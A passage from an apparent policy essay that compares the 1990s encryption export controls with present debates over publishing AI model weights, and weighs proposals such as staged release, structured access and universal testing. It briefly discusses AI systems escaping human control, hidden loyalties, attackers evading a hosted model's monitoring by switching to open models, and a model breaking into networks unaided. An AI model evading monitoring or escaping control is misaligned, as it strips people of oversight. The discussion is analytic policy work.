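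PGP soon spread abroad, and the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. He responded by publishing the program's source code as a printed book. The export rules didn't cover books, and anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him.

### The Clipper chip

The government also tried a compromise. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption with a way in for the police. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy many of the phones. The system, which the government announced in April 1993, used key escrow, meaning that officials kept a copy of every chip's key:

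1. Each chip had its own secret "unit key". Two government agencies each held one share of it.
2. At the start of a call, the two chips agreed on an 80-bit key for that call. Each also sent a 128-bit package containing its serial number (32 bits), the call's key encrypted with its unit key (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits).
3. Police who intercepted the call could open the package with a "family key" common to all the chips and read the serial number.
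4. They could then ask both agencies for their shares, combine them into the unit key, recover the call's key and listen.

Neither agency could decrypt a call alone. If a unit key were 1011, for example, one agency might hold 0110 and the other 1101. Writing a 1 where the two shares differ and a 0 where they match gives 1011, but one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had said it could read, and who would protect the store of keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, asked how a chip could force its owner to send the package. He found that the receiving chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it got a valid package, but it could check only the package's 16-bit checksum because it didn't have the other chip's unit key. The checksum had 65,536 possible values, so someone could try random packages until one passed, which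 would take about 44 minutes on average at 25 tries a second. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police would recover only nonsense.

NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic aim of secure communication that allowed lawful wiretaps, and that no other technology did. That was true for people who used the chip as intended, but the wiretaps were meant for criminals, who had the most reason not to. AT&T remained the only company to make a full product with the system, and the government eventually abandoned it.

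### Keys weak enough to export

Companies could export encryption much more easily if its keys were short, usually at most 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who has to try them all needs twice as long.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits, common in exported products | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours for a Berkeley student using about 250 computers, in January 1997 |
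| 56 bits, the US government's own standard for unclassified data | 72,000 trillion | 56 hours for a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000, in July 1998 |
| 128 bits, available in US versions of web browsers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years to try every key at the 1998 machine's speed |

Web servers had to support the weak keys so that foreign customers could connect, and many still supported them long after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection asked the server for "export-grade" encryption, and flawed browsers accepted the weak key that came back, although they hadn't requested it. The researchers broke such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. More than a quarter of secure websites were vulnerable.

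Two months later, another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing on keys. The attack took about a week of computing to prepare, but because many servers used the same prime number, the team could then break individual connections in about a minute. The weak keys were meant to let American agencies read foreign messages, but two decades later they also exposed Americans to anyone with modest computing power.

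### How the controls ended

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in a report to Congress that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. It recommended easing export controls gradually, without abolishing them, and leaving Americans free to use any encryption within the United States. Most of the committee's members had seen classified evidence, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without it.

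Late that year President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. This didn't satisfy the industry, which was losing sales to foreign competitors. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could also post open source code online if they notified the government.

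### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that took up fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest rules that restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Snuffle showed that almost any good hash function could be made into an encryption system. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to publish either the program or the academic paper explaining it. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

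In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a machine. The majority replied that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it is also useful.

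Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, which US courts rarely accept, and this requirement put no real limits on officials. They could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the case to the President, and no court could review the result. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It said that much software is not expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the strings of 0s and 1s that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool, since most people want to use an encryption program rather than read it.

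That September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but that group never ruled. The similar case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, produced a more durable precedent. The Commerce Department had let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but told him that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. But the judges recognised that national security can outweigh free speech. They did not decide whether these controls were lawful, and returned the case to the lower court because the rules had just changed.

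So neither case ruled out all government restrictions on code. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that source code was speech but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

### Are model weights speech?

A model's weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mostly give instructions to a machine. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea behind it, but even an expert can't learn much by reading a model's billions of numbers. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make it speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment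 probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Other First Amendment arguments start from a model's outputs. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs safeguards. An article in Lawfare goes further, treating language models themselves as a form of pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model may give an answer that nobody at the developer agrees with or even knows about, so the answer isn't one person's communication to another. But it accepts that some laws about weights or outputs could violate the First Amendment.

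Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, but he thinks it usually wouldn't, because most people use hosted models. His argument is weaker if the government also limits who can use hosted models. Researchers who publish weights so that others can test their findings might also have a better claim than a company distributing a product, since the Bernstein majority relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code.

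Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government could still restrict them for a good enough reason. Under the test the Sixth Circuit described, it would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. That would be easier to show for the first open model that could help with pandemic viruses than for the tenth. *Policy Approaches*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, points out that the risks will persist if other countries keep publishing comparable weights.

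Ben Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Bernstein decision is a useful guide to what those protections might be: clear grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and prompt review by a court. They would matter just as much for a hosted model. The June export letter restricted one without any of these protections.

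American law already protects open publication to some extent. The export rules exempt software that its makers have distributed widely, an exemption that Harvard Law Review links to the value of free access to information. A January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration later dropped, also exempted published weights. But officials can narrow such exemptions. In the 1990s they denied encryption software the exemptions available to other public software, and they could try to do the same to open-weight models.

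Constitutional arguments may also matter less in an emergency. In *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects that officials would work around or ignore court rulings on AI that they considered unacceptable.

### Did the feared harms follow?

In the 1990s the FBI warned that unbreakable encryption would let terrorists, drug traffickers and spies communicate with impunity. For years there was little evidence of this. US courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, and officials reported no cases in which encryption had kept them from reading what they intercepted until 2012, when they reported four.

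Those figures understate the loss, because investigators are unlikely to request a wiretap they expect to be useless. Even after the 2000 reforms, strong encryption spread slowly. PGP was awkward to use, and WhatsApp didn't finish turning on end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, until 2016. The absence of disaster in 2005 is therefore weak evidence about a world in which billions of people have encrypted phones and messages.

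Police say they have lost a lot since then. The FBI complains of phones it can't open even with a warrant, although in 2018 it admitted greatly overstating the number. It had claimed nearly 7,800, and *The Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Child-protection groups point out that a company that can't read messages can't search them for images of abuse. Encryption has clearly protected some serious criminals, though nobody can say how many.

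Intelligence agencies and police found ways around encryption. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, has said that the agency coped without Clipper, partly by collecting metadata (records of who contacted whom) in bulk. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency was also spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly weakening commercial encryption. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read millions of messages.

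Export controls delayed ordinary people's protection, even though determined users still got PGP, so the claim that the controls "didn't stop anyone" is also too strong. Blaze writes that the threat of losing foreign sales kept many companies from building in strong encryption while engineers were designing the basic technology of the web. Restrictions on AI might likewise hold back careless or unskilled attackers for a while, even if skilled ones get around them.

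### How far does the comparison hold?

The biggest difference between encryption and AI is that encryption mainly protects its user. Adding 16 bits to a key takes the user almost no extra computation but makes an attacker's search 65,536 times as long. Because the mathematics favours defenders, wide access to encryption made most people safer. AI has no such built-in advantage for defence, and a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography itself.

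Encryption can do harm, as when ransomware gangs use it to lock hospitals out of their own files. But the encryption program PGP could only have helped someone in 1995 hide a plan to start a pandemic, and they would still have needed the biological skill to carry it out. The relatively mild consequences of encryption are therefore poor evidence that publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities would turn out well, though they are better evidence about models that help people write, program or keep their affairs private.

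Encryption was also much easier to make than frontier AI. Zimmermann could write PGP on an ordinary computer using published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes billions of dollars and rare chips. A closer precedent may be CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that it basically worked. Governments can count chips and machine tools at a border, but not copies of a program. CoCom is therefore the better guide to whether governments can slow the training of new models, but once someone publishes a model's weights, PGP is the better comparison.

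Published weights can travel as freely as PGP did, and according to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective. American restrictions would also leave foreign developers free to compete, as they did in the 1990s. But the gap between countries may last longer with AI, because a foreign company can't match a frontier model just by reading a textbook.

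The comparison with encryption fits hosted models least well. *The Crypto Wars Are Back This Time Over AI Models*, by Corgea, which sells security software, argues that the Fable 5 shutdown followed the same pattern as the encryption controls, and that restrictions bind law-abiding people first. But it admits that restrictions on a hosted model are easier to enforce than those on encryption were.

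A hosted model has by design the kind of back door that the government wanted Clipper to put in every telephone, because the developer can read what users type unless it deliberately limits its own access. This lets the developer catch attackers, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it also exposes the private questions of millions of innocent people to the company and to any government that can compel it to share them. An attacker can avoid this monitoring by using an open model, just as a criminal could avoid Clipper by using PGP. Monitoring is therefore most useful while hosted models can do something dangerous that open ones can't.

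The lessons about how to regulate apply more easily to AI. Officials at the National Security Agency gave Blaze a card containing the escrow system and agreed that he could publish what he found. If they had refused, the flaw might have stayed hidden until criminals discovered it. Their cooperation is a good precedent for letting outsiders test a model's safeguards. Vague rules also discouraged criticism. The National Research Council reported that companies hesitated to complain about export controls because they depended on the regulators' goodwill. AI developers are now similarly hesitant to oppose the White House.

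FREAK and Logjam show the danger of governments requiring companies to build in weaknesses. A mechanism inside millions of machines can outlast the policy that created it, whereas a restriction on who may use a hosted model ends when the developer lifts it. The closest equivalent in AI would be a remote off switch in every advanced chip, like the one Buterin would accept as a last resort. Anyone who found a flaw in that switch might be able to shut down data centres around the world, and replacing the chips would take far longer than updating a browser.

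## Which compromises have been proposed, and do they answer both worries?

The Clipper chip was a compromise that failed on both counts, because criminals could avoid it and law-abiding users had to trust the agencies that held the keys. A compromise on AI has to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them without giving whoever controls access too much power. Most proposals do one of these much better than the other.

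### Staged release

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use for spam and fake news. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside research groups examined the full model before its release.

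The pauses produced useful evidence. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had helped select the samples. In a later survey, readers rated the text's credibility out of 10, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

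Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. On a site with a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of them.

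Many critics thought the delay unnecessary. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that only destructive technologies, such as bombs and engineered viruses, require restricted access, and that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know what they can do, as happened with Photoshop. EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and wanted academics to get the full model. In reply to Zhang, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

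By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't settle the argument, because the delay may have worked or the model may never have been very dangerous. Zhang's distinction has held up, but it also means GPT-2 was a poor test of staged release for models that help with viruses or break into networks.

Other people could also copy GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. In August the company said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained and published their own version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Students couldn't afford to copy a frontier model today, but rival developers can catch up within months.

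Releasing small models first is also imprecise, since a smaller model is worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. Developers now usually give the full model to a few users first, then to more. Solaiman notes that the pauses between these stages have no standard length, and that serious research on harms can take months or years.

In a staged release, the developer controls who may see the best version until the last stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests giving that control to a neutral "staged release board". Outside testers could then report unflattering results without fear of losing access. The board would still have little effect on the balance of power if the developer never reached the last stage.

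### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) requires the developer both to limit how people use a model and to prevent them from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could leave medical text out of the training data, or turn away customers who want to offer diagnoses. Either measure fails if a customer can retrain the model, so the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. It can also cap the number of questions each customer asks, which makes it harder to train another model on the answers (distillation).

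Shevlane thinks withholding part of a model's code or data is a poor substitute for hosting the model, because no amount of released information allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its answers, which were often offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find replacement code online and do whatever they liked. With a hosted model, people can use the tool without learning how to rebuild it.

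Shevlane also wants structured access to serve research. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he suggests that researchers could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings and get back the results. Developers could also let them study copies saved at earlier points in training. Nobody has settled how much a developer can reveal this way before someone could reconstruct the model.

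One objection is that the developer keeps the power. Tech Policy Press pointed out that only Microsoft got the underlying model when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Asawa and Gonzalez object that developers still decide which researchers get access, what they may study and when to cut them off.

Shevlane replies that a government or an independent body could make these decisions. One organisation might host models from many developers and set the terms for all of them. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power, because each user gains the freedom to use it but no say in how anyone else does. Some technologies also mainly help people who already have power. For example, if every shop sold handcuffs, the police would still be the only people who could arrest anyone, and an employee can't install surveillance software on the boss's computer.

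The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance better than it fits a model that secures a phone or replaces an expensive supplier. Shevlane's shared host would also have more power than any single developer, so it would need stronger checks.

### Tiers of openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose matching each model's openness to its tested risk:

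- Anyone may download most models.
- If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only credentialed researchers may download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers this way.
- Other people may experiment with such a model in a sandbox, a protected environment that doesn't expose the weights.
- If none of these options is safe, the developer doesn't release the model.

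Government AI safety institutes would write the tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and each test would cover a particular threat. Özcan and her co-authors set no numerical thresholds, so a developer can't yet work out which tier its model belongs in. As an example of how hard it would be to agree, they cite two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and RAND. Both found that an attacker still needed considerable expertise, but they examined different kinds of AI and reached very different views of how urgent the danger was.

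The weakest tier lets approved researchers download the model's weights. If 500 researchers each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%, and nobody could recall the leaked copy. Until a leak happened, only the approved group would have the model, so this tier concentrates access while carrying some of the danger of publishing the weights. A sandbox is safer, but whoever runs it can shut researchers out.

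Tiers help against concentrated power as long as most models qualify for open release. But Özcan and her co-authors acknowledge that future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Most of the world would then lose access just as the models became powerful enough to matter most.

### The same tests for open and closed models

In July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer planned to publish the weights. At present, two companies can treat similar models very differently. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, and no common test existed that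 could show whether R1 was equally dangerous.

The same test needs different conditions for hosted and open-weight models. Testers should try to get past a hosted model's safeguards, but they should test an open-weight model after malicious fine-tuning.

Tse and colleagues would also vary the amount of testing according to how a model compares with the best closed ones. An open-weight model that surpassed them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well behind the frontier would need only simple checks. Developers would test again after any important change to a model's training or tools. The simple checks would spare small developers a heavy burden, but a model's distance from the frontier is a poor measure of danger. If the best closed models can help start a pandemic, a model six months behind them might too.

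Universal tests can limit a developer's power if they cover models that it uses only internally and check for hidden loyalties. But they don't give anyone else the same capability, and whoever runs the tests can use them to delay a rival or a critic. The tests also need to be enforced. The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025 advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release, but signing it is voluntary. One country's tests also can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a model.

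### Publishing the weights later

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Zhang suggested that it at least promise to publish the model by a specific date. Asawa and Gonzalez compare such arrangements to patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in exchange for sharing knowledge with the public. A frontier developer could keep its weights closed while defenders prepare, and then publish them so that nobody could take the model away.

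A fixed date may come before hospitals have repaired their systems. But if the rule is to publish "once defences are ready", a developer that profits from staying closed can always find a defence that isn't ready. A better rule would set a date and let only an independent body postpone it. That body would have to name the unfinished defence and set a new date.

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every four months and publishes each one after a year. The public would always be three models behind. People would be sure to get the older abilities, but the developer would keep its lead.

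Companies that sell hosted access also have little reason to agree to publish a model's weights after a delay. A government could make later publication a condition of its contracts, though it might have to pay more, since the developer would have less time to recover its training costs. If another company publishes an equally capable model first, attackers can use that model instead, so further delay would withhold the weights from the public without denying attackers the ability.

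### Publicly governed labs and computing

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, takes both worries seriously. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he warned that licensing and limits on open-source AI could give a few labs dangerous amounts of power. He proposed a network of non-profit labs across several democracies, funded mostly with public money but independent of any government. They would develop AI that defends people against dangerous AI systems, including ones that have escaped human control.

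The labs would share their advances with one another and keep many of them secret from everyone else. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. It would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. If one member country stopped being a democracy, or one lab lost control of a system, the other labs would have systems of comparable strength.

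Bengio's network would spread power among labs, but not to the public, which would have to trust work done in secret. Every additional lab would be another target for thieves. The umbrella organisation could itself become a central authority, and governments could cut the funding of a lab that displeased them. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, still supports the broader idea that the world should manage advanced AI as a global public good, because misuse, concentrated power and loss of control are all global risks.

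Public computing for researchers is a more modest proposal. Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions with enough computing power and staff to work at the frontier, train researchers and advise policymakers. They point out that some AI companies began with similar aims, then took investors' money because research had become expensive. To avoid this, governments, companies and philanthropists would have to support the institutions permanently.

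Shevlane thinks building ever larger models is becoming engineering, and that academics should instead concentrate on understanding the models companies build. That would cost far less, but researchers would need the companies' permission. With their own computers, they could at least study open-weight models without asking anyone. Neither approach stops an attacker directly, but both could produce the independent testers that most of the other proposals require.

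### Equal capability for courts, legislatures and opposition

The report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and his co-authors recommends giving several independent parties access to frontier systems. A country could apply this to its own institutions by giving the courts, the legislature, public auditors and opposition parties an equally capable model on the same day a ministry begins to use one.

Suppose a government uses AI to draft 400 emergency regulations in a week. A committee with ten staff couldn't read them all closely, but with a good model it could find the few that move power to the president and ask its lawyers to check them. Auditors could use a model to test whether an automated benefits system follows the law, and judges could use one to examine evidence prepared by the government's model.

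Besides an equal model, these institutions need enough computing power, people who can use the model, and a legal right to government records, since a model can't audit documents that a ministry withholds. They also shouldn't all depend on one hosted service, because a president could cut off the opposition's access with an order like the one that shut down Fable 5. A second supplier, or a copy on the legislature's own secure servers, would make that harder. Keeping the usage logs from the executive would prevent it from using them to read its opponents' plans.

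This proposal adds only a small number of identifiable users, so it increases the risk of misuse much less than publishing the weights would. But it doesn't reduce misuse by anyone else. It also depends on people obeying the institutions it strengthens. For example, a court with an excellent model can expose an illegal order but can't stop an automated army from carrying it out.

### Comparing the proposals

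The table scores each proposal from 0 (no help) to 3 (solves most of the problem). The scores are rough judgements of how much each proposal would help if people carried it out competently.

| Proposal | Misuse | Power concentration | Who decides | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 1 | 1 | The developer, or a neutral board | Yes, until the weights are out |
| Structured access | 2 | 0 | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | Mostly, by withdrawing access |
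| Tiered openness | 2 | 1 | Safety institutes and developers | Not after a download |
| Universal testing | 2 | 1 | Whoever runs the tests | A wrongful refusal, yes; a wrongful publication, no |
| Delayed publication of weights | 1 | 2 | The developer, or an independent body | Not after publication |
| Publicly governed labs | 1 | 2 | The labs and their umbrella organisation | Members can change the rules, but can't recall stolen weights |
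| Public computing | 1 | 1 | Funders and research institutions | Yes |
| Equal capability for other institutions | 0 | 2 | The legislature | Yes, but whoever can withdraw access gains power |

No proposal scores 2 on both worries, which is a reason to combine them. Combining them is difficult because, as the last column shows, mistakes are easiest to undo when someone can withdraw the model, and opponents of restriction fear that power.

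### Testing a package

One combination uses universal testing, delayed publication and equal capability for other institutions:

1. An independent body tests every model above a certain level of ability, including models that a developer uses only internally.
2. If the model would be safe even after malicious fine-tuning, the developer may publish the weights immediately. Otherwise it hosts the model and gives defenders access first. Companies that sell to the government promise to publish the weights after nine months. The body can postpone this for a stated reason, and the wait ends early if someone else publishes a comparable model.
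3. The legislature, courts, auditors and opposition parties get the model on the same day as the executive.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended network without human help in the British test, so the body would not allow immediate publication. If another company's open-weight model matched it after 200 days, roughly the lag that Epoch AI measured in October, the wait would end about 70 days early. By then, well-run companies could have repaired many of their flaws, though many hospitals would still be exposed. The legislature's security staff could meanwhile use the model to search their network for intruders, including the executive's spies.

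The package would give defenders much less time if a foreign developer caught up after 60 days. The body might also keep postponing publication until every hospital had updated, so the law should limit the total delay. Still, defenders could repair most of the damage from a mistake, and the public would eventually get the model.

If a model can guide a trained biologist through making a pandemic virus, delaying its publication by nine months would achieve very little, because defences against a pandemic take much longer to build. The independent body would have to keep postponing publication. It would be more honest to withhold this ability indefinitely and publish a version of the model without it.

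Restricting help with making viruses would do little to concentrate power, since courts can check a government and citizens can resist one without such help. The restriction would mainly burden vaccine researchers, who would have to apply for hosted access. Those in countries without a frontier developer would again depend on a decision made abroad.

But developers can't yet reliably remove one ability from a frontier model, and if they failed, the body would have to keep the entire model closed. The other institutions could still use a hosted version that refused dangerous requests in biology. If a single developer anywhere published a model with the ability intact, only defences outside the model would remain.
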